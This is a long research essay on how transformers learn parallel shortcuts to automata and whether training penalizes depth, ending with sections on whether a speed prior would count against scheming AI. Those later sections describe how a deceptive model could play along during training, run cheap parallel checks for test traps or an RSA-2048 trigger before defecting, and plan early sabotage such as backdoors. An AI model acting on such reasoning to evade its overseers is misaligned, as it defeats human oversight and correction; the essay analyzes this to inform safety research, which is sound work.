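A transformer can compute parity in one layer at any length because attention can count. Liu and colleagues extended this to a large class of machines using a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. The theorem shows that any semiautomaton breaks down into simple parts, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The parts form a cascade, in which each part reads the input and the states of the parts before it. Some parts are memory units, and the others are groups, meaning sets of reversible moves. If all the groups break down further into counters, the semiautomaton is called solvable. A transformer can simulate a counter in one layer by adding, and a memory unit in one layer by attending to the most recent write.

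For solvable machines, the second theorem therefore gives a number of layers that depends only on the number of states, growing roughly as |Q|² log |Q|. For five states this is already 40 to 60 layers before any constant factor, while doubling needs ten layers for 1,024 inputs and would need 50 only for about 10^15. The width bound is worse, since it has a term that grows like |Q|^(2^|Q|), which is about 2 × 10^22 for five states. The theorem shows that depth doesn't have to grow with input length, but for a machine with more than a few states, the network it guarantees would be far too large to build.

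Some machines need far fewer layers than the general bound. Tracking the token on a row of cells takes only two, for any input length and any number of cells. The first layer adds up the moves as if the row had no ends. The second finds the last time the token touched an end, and the moves since then give its position. With five cells, the network finds that moment by looking for the shortest recent stretch in which the sum takes five different values, because the token must touch an end during such a stretch. The construction needs an MLP whose width grows with T and an operation that standard transformers lack, taking the maximum of several values. Without that operation, the MLP has to be either deeper or exponentially wide in the number of cells.

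The smallest machine that is not solvable has five states, and its inputs can produce every even permutation of them, meaning every rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps. Liu and colleagues gave the number of states as 60 in 2022 and changed it to five in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2023. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width cannot simulate a non-solvable machine for long inputs unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most complexity theorists believe to be different, are the same.

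Shortcuts also exist for some tasks that need unlimited memory. Context-free languages allow arbitrarily deep nesting, like the brackets in a computer program, which no finite set of states can track. According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), logarithmic depth is enough to recognize them if the input includes padding symbols that give the network room to work. The general construction needs a great many of these symbols, though fewer if the grammar is unambiguous. The shortcut is exponentially faster than serial parsing but uses more space.

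### What trained transformers learned

The theorems show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on 19 semiautomata. The networks had 1 to 16 layers, eight heads and a width of 512. Each input was a random sequence of 100 symbols, and the network had to predict the state at every position. Training used at most a few million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so memorizing them would not have helped.

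For each of the 19 machines, at least one network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. These figures are from the best of 20 runs, and the typical run often did much worse. The table gives the smallest number of layers at which the best run passed 99%, and the median run's accuracy at that depth.

| Semiautomaton | States | Layers needed | Median accuracy | Solvable |
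|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, up to four deep | 31 | 1 | 98.8% | Yes |
| Token on a row of nine cells | 9 | 2 | 100% | Yes |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 83.0% | Yes |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 7 | 77.2% | No |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 10 | 74.1% | Yes |
| All permutations of four objects | 24 | 13 | 91.0% | Yes |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 13 | 91.2% | No |

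More complicated machines generally needed more layers, as the theory suggests. The machine built from the even permutations of five objects took seven layers, matching the seven rounds that doubling needs for 100 inputs. This may be a coincidence, since the even permutations of four objects took ten layers, although they form a solvable subgroup of the larger group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger machine may be easier to learn because its 60 possible states give the network more information about its mistakes. Extra layers sometimes reduced accuracy. On a machine that tracks three parities at once, the best three-layer network reached 99.9% and the best 16-layer network only 80.6%.

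These networks had at most 16 layers, too few to process 100 inputs one step per layer, so the experiment can't show whether training would produce a shortcut in a network deep enough to also solve the task step by step.

Other attempts to train shortcuts have had mixed results. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tests machines that attach numerical weights to their transitions, using inputs of length 64. Transformers learned more than half of the machines to the target error, but the six layers expected from doubling were not always enough. For some machines, even the largest number of layers tried was not enough.

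### Which shortcut they learned

High accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. In networks trained on the row of cells, Liu and colleagues found heads that attended evenly to all earlier positions and others that picked out the moments when the token touched an end, as their two-layer construction does. They don't claim that the networks carry out the construction exactly. *Investigating Shortcuts to Automata in Gridworld*, an informal follow-up project, examined the algorithms networks learn by replacing parts of their internal activity to see which parts their answers depended on. Some networks appeared to use something like the construction, but their internal structure varied greatly with the architecture and the training settings.

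The best evidence for doubling comes from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), in which Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. The task is a good stand-in for others because any finite automaton can be translated into rearrangements of five or more objects. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order off the model's internal activity at each layer. A model that goes step by step gets one more position right per layer, so after five layers the probe should succeed on about five positions, compared with about 32 for a model that uses doubling. They also replaced the internal activity for the beginning of a sequence with that from a different sequence, to see at which layers the answer still depended on it.

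All the models learned one of two methods. The first matches doubling. The second first works out whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which needs only a constant number of layers and rules out half of the possible answers. It then uses doubling for the rest. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step computation, nor of a method that solves the whole task in a constant number of layers, even where a transformer could in theory carry one out. Which method a model learned varied from run to run, but Li and colleagues could steer it by first training the model on a related task. Models found the second method harder to carry out reliably, and it sometimes did much worse on long sequences.

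No theory predicts which shortcut a transformer will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists as an open question when training favors shortcuts based on a machine's algebraic structure, like those of Krohn and Rhodes, over step-by-step or tree-like solutions.

### Where the shortcuts fail

If the MLP in the counting shortcut has memorized the parity of each count, it hasn't learned the parity of counts that never came up in training. Liu and colleagues trained parity networks on sequences of 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them with the share of 1s varied from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, and it was lowest on sequences whose number of 1s had been rare in training. When 90% of the bits are 1s, a typical sequence has 36 of them. With fair bits, fewer than one sequence in ten million has 36 or more, and training used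 at most five million sequences. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one input at a time, stayed at 100% accuracy.

The networks also did worse on low counts than on equally unusual high ones. Liu and colleagues think the networks had linked count to position, because low counts mostly occur near the start of a sequence in training. Their evidence is that shifting the position markers by random amounts during training made low counts much easier.

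Transformers trained on sequences of 40 inputs and tested on up to 128 also lost accuracy quickly beyond the training length, on both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM remained perfect. Randomly shifting the position markers helped here too but didn't solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause.

Transformers were also more sensitive than LSTMs to missing information during training. When Liu and colleagues revealed the correct state at only some positions, the LSTM still learned to track permutations of five objects, but the transformer's accuracy dropped as they revealed fewer states. Parity was easy enough that the transformer still learned it.

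A shortcut does not have to be brittle. The doubling construction is exact on every input up to the length it was built for, and its MLP handles only functions on states, all of which can appear in training. The counting shortcut fails because it replaces the two-valued state with a count that can take many values.

### Getting step-by-step solutions back

Liu and colleagues then looked for ways to make a transformer compute step by step. They used a scratchpad, an early form of chain of thought, in which the network outputs each state as text before processing the next input. It can then find the next state with one lookup, using the last state and the current input.

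The scratchpad alone made no difference on longer sequences, because a network can ignore the written states and use the same parallel shortcut as before. It worked only with a recency bias, which makes attention give more weight to nearby positions. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM on longer sequences and on sequences with a different share of 1s, but it lost the entire speed advantage because its depth was again proportional to the length of the input.

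In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers to write out every intermediate state, then removed the written states a few at a time until the network had to give the final state directly. A network could respond by doing the old steps in sequence, one per layer, or by finding a parallel shortcut.

The experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues included four-layer networks on chains of 15 to 25 steps. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks learned to do without the written states more often than deep ones, the opposite of what you would expect if each step moved into its own layer. Accuracy on unusual inputs fell as more of the written states disappeared, consistent with a switch from the step-by-step method to a brittle shortcut. Counters that repeat after a prime number of steps were the hardest to learn without written states.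 They suspect this is because a prime counter can't be split into smaller ones, the way a counter of length 6 splits into counters of lengths 2 and 3.

They also proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that this kind of training can succeed where direct training is computationally hard. The task was to find the parity of a few bits hidden among many others. The network first learns to compute it with written steps, then learns to do it in one pass as training removes those steps. The network could represent the one-pass solution from the start, but finding it from the answers alone would have taken too much computation.

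## Whether trained networks prefer shallow solutions or cannot build deep ones

The networks Liu and colleagues trained had too few layers to process one input per layer, so they had to learn a shortcut or fail, whether or not training favors shallow solutions.

A limit on computation rules out anything beyond it but has no effect below it, while a penalty counts against every additional unit. A network with 12 layers is limited to 12 sequential steps. If training also penalized depth, the network would learn to solve a task in three layers rather than nine whenever both methods worked equally well. A speed prior is a penalty, since in both Levin's and Schmidhuber's versions every doubling of the running time halves a program's weight. A shortcut is therefore evidence of a speed prior only if the slower solution would also have fit in the network.

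### The cost of a forward pass

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Running time could influence this process only if the loss included it and changing a weight changed it. The loss for a standard transformer does not include running time. Changing a weight does not change running time either, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions in every forward pass, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Total computation and serial depth therefore stay constant during training and do not affect which way the weights move.

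*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that when a network runs several times on the same input, an ordinary gradient also cannot adjust the number of runs. Training fixes this number and updates the weights as if it would never change. The developer or an outer procedure may then choose a different number, and any pressure toward speed comes from that choice.

A transformer can solve problems with many more reasoning steps than it has layers if the steps can be done in parallel. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies a task in which a transformer follows a chain of links from one symbol to the next. A network that follows one link per layer covers 12 links in 12 layers. By following links at many positions at once, L layers can cover between about 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) links, ignoring constant factors.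 For 12 layers, that is between roughly 2,000 and 177,000. A cap on layers still rules out long chains of steps that must be done in order.

Li and colleagues ran their state-tracking experiments mainly on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, using sequences of 100 rearrangements. At one rearrangement per layer, the model could track only 12, so its limited depth is enough to explain why they found no step-by-step computation.

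Li and colleagues' results for three objects are more informative. Three objects have only six possible orders, and a transformer can track them in a constant number of layers by counting swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3. This method also fit in the network, and for long sequences it should be shallower than doubling. Yet they found no model that used it for the whole task. If training strongly penalized depth, the constant-depth method should appear at least sometimes. Its absence is only weak evidence against such a penalty, because the method may be harder to learn.

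### What could act as a price

Several other pressures do affect the weights, though none of them charges directly for time.

A language model has to fit many tasks into one set of weights, so a solution that uses fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which affects the loss. Repeating an operation at every position reuses the same weights, but each additional layer needs its own. For 1,024 inputs, a step-by-step solution needs 1,024 copies of the same transition rule, one per layer, while doubling needs ten layers. Competition for weights therefore penalizes depth and wide layers, like the 8,192 neurons of the counting shortcut, but not repeating an operation across positions. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so a longer chain needs no new weights and the penalty on depth largely disappears.

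Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. This affects depth indirectly, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. This sum grows from layer to layer, so a late layer needs larger weights than an early one to change it by the same proportion. Weight decay therefore slightly discourages computation in late layers. But it also discourages some shortcuts, such as the doubling construction, whose weights grow with the length of the input.

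Developers pay for every layer and every unit of width, so they have a reason to limit total computation when they choose a model's size. They also have to wait for the layers to run in order. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* notes that with a fixed budget, doubling the number of runs per training episode halves the number of episodes. It recommends starting with few runs and adding more until the model performs well. This finds a low cap, but nothing then pushes the network to use less computation than the cap allows.

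A model that chooses when to stop can be penalized during training for running longer. Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) lets a network process the same input repeatedly, adds a penalty to the loss for continuing, and adjusts the stopping rule by gradient descent. It is an exception to the claim that gradients cannot adjust the number of runs. With a penalty of 0.001 per pass, handling 1,024 inputs one per pass adds 1.024 to the loss, while doubling takes 10 passes and adds 0.01. Doubling performs about nine times as many useful operations when it computes the parity at every position, but the penalty counts only passes, so it penalizes serial depth. Using fewer passes also reduces the hardware's total computation, because each pass uses the same amount. Developers can penalize the length of written reasoning in a similar way.

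| Pressure | What it charges for | Depth | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for weights | Weights in use | Charges for layers that need their own weights | Charges for width, but not for repetition across positions |
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | Slightly discourages work in late layers | No direct charge |
| Developer's choice of size | The whole network | Sets a cap | Sets a cap |
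| Penalty on repeated passes | Number of passes | Charges for every pass | Charges for every pass, whether or not it does useful work |

### More ways to arrange parallel circuits

In response to philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, Quintin Pope, an AI researcher skeptical of deceptive alignment, gave a reason to expect shallow solutions even without an explicit penalty on depth. Suppose a problem can be solved either by one circuit of depth n or by two parallel circuits of depth n/2, and both solutions fix the same number of parameters. Pope claimed that far more parameter settings implement the parallel solution, because the two short circuits can sit at different depths relative to each other, while the steps of the long circuit have to stay in order. If training tends to find the solution that the most parameter settings implement, it should favor the parallel one.

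Suppose a network has 12 layers and the long circuit has eight steps, each of which needs a later layer than the one before. The circuit can be placed in 495 ways. Two independent four-step chains can each be placed in 495 ways, so together they have 495 × 495 = 245,025 placements. Both solutions perform eight operations, so a prior that counts operations would treat them equally. The two chains have 495 times as many placements, which would favor them by about nine bits solely because they are shallower.

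The advantage of the two short chains shrinks as the number of spare layers grows. In an eight-layer network, the long chain fits in only one way and the two short ones in 4,900. In a 36-layer network, the ratio falls to about 115, and it approaches 70 as the number of layers grows. Pope described the parts of the long serial chain as having fixed relative depths, which is strictly true only when there are no spare layers.

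Two parallel circuits usually also need a step that combines their results. If this ninth step has to come after both chains, the parallel solution has 175,252 placements, still 354 times as many as the serial one, which is an advantage of about 8.5 bits. But the weights also have to encode the extra step, and if that takes more than 8.5 bits of precision in total, the serial solution has more weight settings. A realistic step would probably take far more, since a layer in the doubling construction for five states has about 4,800 parameters. The freedom to place circuits in different layers therefore matters only between solutions that need almost exactly the same number of parameters. When a shortcut in a transformer needs far fewer layers than the step-by-step method, the weights it saves matter much more than this freedom.

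Pope also argued for a bias against depth on the more general ground that any step of reasoning can fail, so it is best to take as few steps in sequence as possible. But if each of eight steps succeeds 99% of the time, all eight succeed about 92% of the time, whether they form one chain or two chains that both have to work. The argument therefore supports a penalty on the number of necessary steps, and so on total computation, unless the parallel chains are backups for each other.

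### Whether counting settings predicts training

Pope's argument depends on training behaving roughly like a random draw from all the settings that fit the data. Bayesian statistics describes learning in a similar way. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on the branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks, cautions that the relation between training and Bayesian learning is "not understood at present".

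The essay also shows that counting a solution's parameters can be misleading. In its example, a learner infers a program from data, and the machine running the program sometimes misreads a symbol. A symbol adds less complexity if the program can recover from misreading it, so a Bayesian learner prefers programs that correct errors, other things being equal. One way to correct errors is to run the program several times and take a majority vote, which takes longer on a machine that does one thing at a time. A network could run the copies side by side, so three copies would triple the total computation but add only the vote to the depth. The bias toward error correction would therefore conflict with a penalty on total computation but barely with one on depth.

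In one small case, counting solutions did predict what training found. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) estimates what share of a network's solutions compute P simple parts and combine them in a tree. Such a tree needs at least log₂(P + 1) layers, rounded up. Each layer beyond that minimum divides the estimated share by at least W^P, where W is the network's width. With three parts and a width of eight, each extra layer divides it by at least 512. On a benchmark with three parts, the share of randomly initialized networks that learned such a solution peaked at the width and depth the estimate predicted.

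This count, however, assumes that the number of tree-like solutions stays fixed as layers are added, while Pope's argument depends on a circuit gaining more possible positions. The choice of assumption affects how fast a given solution's share falls as the network gets deeper, and one benchmark isn't enough to show which assumption is right.

Pope's empirical support was a 2016 paper by Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie on residual networks for recognizing images. In these networks, as in transformers, each block adds its output to a running record, so a signal can go through a block or around it. A network with 12 blocks therefore has 4,096 paths from input to output, of which 924 go through exactly six blocks and only one goes through all 12. Veit and colleagues found that in a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. This shows that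 short paths have more influence on how the weights change, but not that more weight settings implement shallow solutions. It therefore supports the idea that shallow solutions are easier to learn at least as much as it supports Pope's count.

### Giving a network room for both solutions

To test whether trained networks prefer shallow solutions or cannot build deep ones, you would train a network with enough layers for both a serial and a shallow solution, starting from many different random weights, and check which solution each run learned. The task in *Sequential Group Composition* would suit this test. Combining eight elements takes eight steps in sequence or three rounds in pairs, and a two-layer network can do it with a width on the order of 2^8, or 256. A wide enough 12-layer network would have room for all three solutions. But the paper constructs its deeper solutions by hand and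 analyzes training only for the two-layer network. A complete test would also have to match the solutions' numbers of operations and weights, since otherwise a preference for the shallow solution could be a preference for the smaller one.

In the closest experiment so far, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to output 16 different numbers from smallest to largest (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*). Each step requires finding the next larger number in the input, which one attention layer can do. After training, they switched off attention in the second layer. Accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero, which showed whether each network needed that layer's attention.

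If training substantially penalized either depth or total computation, you would expect nearly all the networks to use only one layer. When the starting weights had the same scale in both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. Gatmiry and colleagues then raised the scale in the second layer from 0.01 to 0.013, and all 100 networks used both. When they instead raised the scale in the first layer to 0.012, none did.

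When all layers of a four-layer network started at the same scale, none of 50 runs used only the first layer. Some used two layers, some three and some all four. When the later layers started at half the scale of the first, 14 of the 50 runs used only the first layer. A cap on layers cannot explain these differences, because every network had enough layers for the one-layer solution.

The two-layer experiment also tests Pope's premise. The architecture and task were the same in all three conditions, so the same parameter settings implemented each solution. Yet the share of two-layer solutions changed from 26% in one condition to 100% and 0% in the other two. A defender of the counting argument could count settings near the starting point more heavily, but the bias would then depend on how the developer initializes the network and would no longer be a general preference for shallow solutions.

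Networks also used more width than they needed. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two attention heads, though one head would have been large enough to do the whole task. Every network lost most of its accuracy when either head was removed. Unneeded heads became more common only in networks with four or eight heads per layer.

The difficulty of the task relative to the network's size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, nearly all the two-layer networks used one layer, while with 512 most used both. Increasing the width from 32 to 80 reduced the share that used both layers from 100% to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues think networks use the second layer when one layer has trouble telling neighboring numbers apart. If so, they use additional depth because it helps, and wider networks need less of it.

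The one-layer solutions failed on sequences longer than those in training, while the two-layer ones handled them almost perfectly. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions did better on long inputs, so neither kind of solution was reliably more robust.

Sorting is an imperfect test because the two-layer solution uses both more depth and more total computation than the one-layer solution. Its second layer mostly makes the first layer's lookup more accurate. The result is evidence against a strong penalty on either depth or total computation, but it can't show whether training would favor a chain or a tree with the same number of operations.

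Li and colleagues came close to testing that choice in a side experiment. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 rearrangements of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and 100. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so at the first stage each model could in principle have handled one rearrangement per layer. Two of the five ended up with doubling and three with the version that finds the swap count first. None ended up with the serial method, although the first stage had enough room for it, but by the end only a shortcut could have worked.

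A rival explanation is that gradient descent finds shallow solutions more easily, even if it has no preference among finished solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second develops, no errors remain to train the second. *Sequential Group Composition* summarizes many experiments in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. The short gradient paths in residual networks also support this explanation. But the hidden-parity result of Tsilivis and colleagues shows that shallow solutions aren't always easier to find. If ease of learning explains the shortcuts, changing the starting weights, the order of the training tasks or the supervision of intermediate steps should change which solution appears. All three have done so in experiments.

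### How language models use their layers

If training penalized depth, a deep language model would finish easy problems in a few layers and leave the rest idle. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the work of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, although it still affected the next token. They concluded that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes few results that other layers build on.

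They then tested whether harder problems use later layers, with mathematics problems at several difficulty levels and questions that require combining several facts. The layers that mattered were about the same whatever the difficulty or the number of facts, though they used only 20 examples for each level. In simple arithmetic, later steps of the calculation didn't happen in later layers. If a network's depth is capped but using layers below the cap isn't penalized, it has no reason to finish easy problems early. It is more surprising that hard problems didn't use more layers, since those layers were available without penalty.

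Another of their experiments suggests that training doesn't keep computation shallow when more layers are available. They trained linear maps to predict the internal activity of a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters from that of one with 1.5 billion. Each layer in the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, so the middle of one matched the middle of the other. The large model therefore appears to spread similar work over more layers in smaller steps. If training penalized depth, you would expect it to do that work in about the same number of layers as the small model, or fewer. The comparison only measures how similar the two models' activity is, so it doesn't show that the larger model needs all those layers.

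Other studies disagree about whether the use of depth varies. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that models use a roughly constant share of their layers regardless of their size or the difficulty of the task, and that training them to write long chains of thought didn't increase that share. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found, by removing layers, that the early ones matter most for retrieving information, while the middle and later ones are essential for reasoning. According to the paper, the results depend heavily on the task, the model and the measure.

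In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more carefully. Their models read short family stories and had to name the relationship between two people, which required combining two to ten stated relationships. The answer was always a single token, so all the reasoning had to happen in one forward pass. They checked what each model would have answered if it had stopped after a given layer. They also replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a slightly different story, to see at which layers information about each relationship still mattered.

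Models that had not trained on the task showed limited signs of varying how much depth they use. Some of the larger ones began to find the answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the stories. When all the weights could change, longer chains took more layers to solve, especially in larger models. When only the attention weights changed, through small adjustments that preserved the model's general language ability, the answer appeared at about the same layer for every chain length, though information from longer chains still moved through more layers.

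The models Curth and colleagues trained had at least 12 layers, so they could in principle have used one layer per relationship. A chain of ten relationships would take up to ten layers this way, or about four rounds by doubling. But a language model also needs some layers to turn pieces of words into concepts and others to choose the next word, which leaves fewer for the chain. The results rule out a purely constant-depth solution in the fully retrained models, but they don't rule out doubling, which, like the serial method, needs more layers for longer chains.

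The two kinds of training may have produced different results because language ability and reasoning compete for the same weights. The fully retrained models used much more of their depth, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relationships. Models that had to stay good at language kept their layers closer to their original uses. Curth and colleagues similarly conclude that preserving language ability probably limits which layers are free for additional reasoning.

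Csordás and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch on mathematics problems. One was a standard transformer and the other was MoEUT, a looped design that uses the same weights in successive layers. Both used later layers for later steps of the calculation, a pattern that was absent from most of the large pretrained models' examples. The effect was stronger in the looped model, and strongest when that model was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, this change raised the looped model's accuracy from 36% to 63%, while the standard transformer improved only from 41% to 48%. The layer comparison rests on four examples, but the results are what you would expect if language models use little serial depth partly because each additional step takes up weights, and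 not because training penalizes the time it takes.

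## Which cost a deceptive model would have to pay

Standard training doesn't charge a network for its running time, but a developer could add a charge, for instance a penalty on each repeated pass. Whether that would keep schemers out depends on what scheming costs. The speed argument against deception has four premises:

1. A schemer does reasoning that an honest model doesn't need.
2. This extra reasoning uses up some kind of computation.
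3. Training penalizes that kind of computation.
4. The penalty outweighs whatever else favors the schemer.

A speed prior counts against scheming only if scheming uses the kind of computation that training penalizes. A penalty on depth does not affect a schemer whose extra reasoning runs in parallel with its work on the task, and a penalty on total computation barely affects one that adds a few operations to the end of a long serial computation.

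Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* describes two ways in which training could penalize extra reasoning. Gradient descent could favor fast solutions for their own sake, which would be a speed prior in the usual sense. Or the extra reasoning could lower the model's score, because computation that goes into scheming isn't available for the task. The second penalty doesn't require a speed prior, and it can occur in a network with a fixed number of layers. A schemer that uses some layers for its own plans does worse on a task that needs every layer, but it can use layers the task leaves idle without lowering its score.

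### Three kinds of extra reasoning

Carlsmith divides a deceptive model's extra reasoning into deciding to play along, checking whether to defect yet, and secretly acting against its overseers early.

A schemer starts from a goal that lies beyond training and reasons backward to the conclusion that it should perform well now. It has to predict the consequences of good performance, including whether training will then leave its goal unchanged and whether it will later get a chance to pursue that goal.

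This reasoning has to come first only if the model does no work on the task until it has decided to. A network can instead compute a good answer and the decision to give it at the same time, then combine the two at the end. Ordinary processors do something similar when they start on an instruction before it is clear whether the program will need it. The decision is also the same on every training input, so the model can store it.

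Working out what the trainers want is harder to postpone, because a model can't search for a good answer without some idea of what makes an answer good. But a sycophant also has to work this out, so it is an extra step only compared with a saint, which already has the trainers' aims built in.

Whether to defect depends on the current input, so a deceptive model can store the rule for checking but has to compute the result each time. The check can run in parallel with the task. In a language model it may not add any serial depth, because the model runs once for every token, and a check that finishes too late to affect one token can still affect the next.

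Carlsmith expects the check to be harder than the decision to play along, at least for models only somewhat above human level. He compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of what the person sees. A schemer that waits too long gives its overseers time to improve their defenses, and thinking too much about escape makes it do worse on its task.

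A hard check needs many operations, but not necessarily much depth. If a model looks for 64 independent signs that a situation is a test, it can examine them all at once and add up the results in six rounds of pairwise addition. Carlsmith suggests making traps more sophisticated so that schemers need more reasoning to detect them. This would make a limit on depth more effective only if a model needed a long chain of inferences to see through the traps. Adding more clues would mainly increase the total computation.

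The last kind of reasoning is about what Carlsmith calls early undermining, such as inserting backdoors into code or sabotaging safety research before any escape. At least part of this reasoning has to follow the work on the task. The model needs a program before it can insert a backdoor, and its excuse for a suspicious line of code has to fit that line. It can't store any of this in advance, because it changes with every task. Carlsmith compares such a model to a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can pretend to be loyal by doing what a loyal employee does but needs further skills to sabotage the bomb and get away with it.

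Early undermining is also optional, since a schemer can behave exactly like a model that only wants a high score until a clear opportunity arrives. Carlsmith points out that this makes the schemer less dangerous in the meantime, and that its good work may help people close off the opportunities it is waiting for. But waiting also lets the schemer skip the reasoning most certain to add serial depth.

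| Extra reasoning | Has to come before the task? | Can run beside it? | Can the model store it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to play along | Only if the model won't start without a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Working out what the trainers want | Largely, but a sycophant does this too | Partly | Yes, if it stores their aims |
| Checking whether to defect | No | Yes | Only the rule for checking |
| Early undermining | No, part of it comes after | Partly | No |

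### Whether planning has to happen in sequence

A limit on depth would be more useful if deciding to pretend to be aligned took a long chain of steps that no circuit could shorten. The main theoretical reason to expect such chains is that planning in Markov decision processes is difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from this that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

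In a Markov decision process, an agent in each state chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The planning problem is to find the choices with the highest expected reward. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, proves the underlying result, which is that this problem is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P can be translated into a complete one, so a highly parallel method for planning would provide one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists think that some problems in P have no such method.

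The standard way to solve a planning problem with a fixed number of steps is to work backward. The planner finds the best last action for each state, uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. A 64-step plan takes 64 rounds of this process.

If each action always has the same result, the planner can use doubling instead of working backward. It finds the best two-step route between every pair of states, combines these into the best four-step routes, and reaches 64 steps after six rounds. With 100 states, each connected to all the others, working backward compares 640,000 options and doubling compares six million. Doubling does about nine times as much work in about a tenth of the rounds, which resembles the shortcuts that transformers learn. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the versions of the planning problem without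 chance can be solved very quickly in parallel.

Chance prevents this because the planner can no longer aim for a particular midpoint. The best action halfway through depends on where the agent has ended up by chance, so a table of best routes isn't enough. Without chance, the summary stays the same size in every round, but with chance, a summary of the next 32 steps may have to cover an enormous number of possible strategies.

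The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the planning problem, and it sets no minimum depth for a short plan. Deciding to perform well during training is a short plan, with only a few steps and little role for chance in any of them. The model has a goal for later, and training would change a model that performs badly, so it should perform well.

Even a short plan that involves chance needs much less serial depth than a language model's forward pass provides. Suppose the plan has four steps, 1,000 states and 16 actions. At each step, the planner multiplies 1,000 values by their probabilities, adds them up, adds the reward, and picks the best of the 16 actions. With two-input gates, this takes 1 + 10 + 1 + 4 = 16 levels, or 64 for the whole plan, while a forward pass has a depth in the thousands.

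How well planning parallelizes also depends on the kind of plan. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues studied plans with a limited number of steps. The problems ranged from highly parallelizable to needing exponential memory, depending on how they described the process and which strategies they allowed.

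Planning an actual takeover is more likely to require sequential reasoning, because it would take many steps and depend on the reactions of people whose thoughts the model can't observe. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning with partly hidden states is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe makes it harder than any problem in P. But a schemer doesn't need to plan a takeover to perform well in training, and can wait until its check suggests an opportunity. Difficult honest tasks, such as running a research project, also need long plans under uncertainty, so a cap low enough to prevent takeover planning would limit honest models too.

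### Three model programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares honest and deceptive models by writing them as three short programs. Each program contains the same search procedure, which tries actions and keeps the one that best serves a goal. The programs differ in which goal they store and what they do before the search.

The fast honest program stores a good approximation of the trainers' goal and searches for actions that serve it.

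The simple deceptive program stores the simplest possible goal, perhaps making paperclips. On every input, it reasons about the world outside training until it concludes that it has to pass training to get there. It then works out what the trainers reward and searches for that.

The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether it is still in training. As long as the test indicates training, the program does what the honest program does. The essay's example of a test is whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Trainers couldn't fake this, because nobody knows its two prime factors. To check proposed factors, the program multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers. That takes about a million one-bit multiplications, which can all run at once, followed by additions in a tree, so the test adds many operations but comparatively little depth.

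| Program | What it has to store besides the search procedure | What it has to compute besides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Trainers' goal | Nothing |
| Simple deceptive | Simplest goal | The reasons to play along, and the trainers' goal |
| Fast deceptive | Trainers' goal, simplest goal and test | The test |

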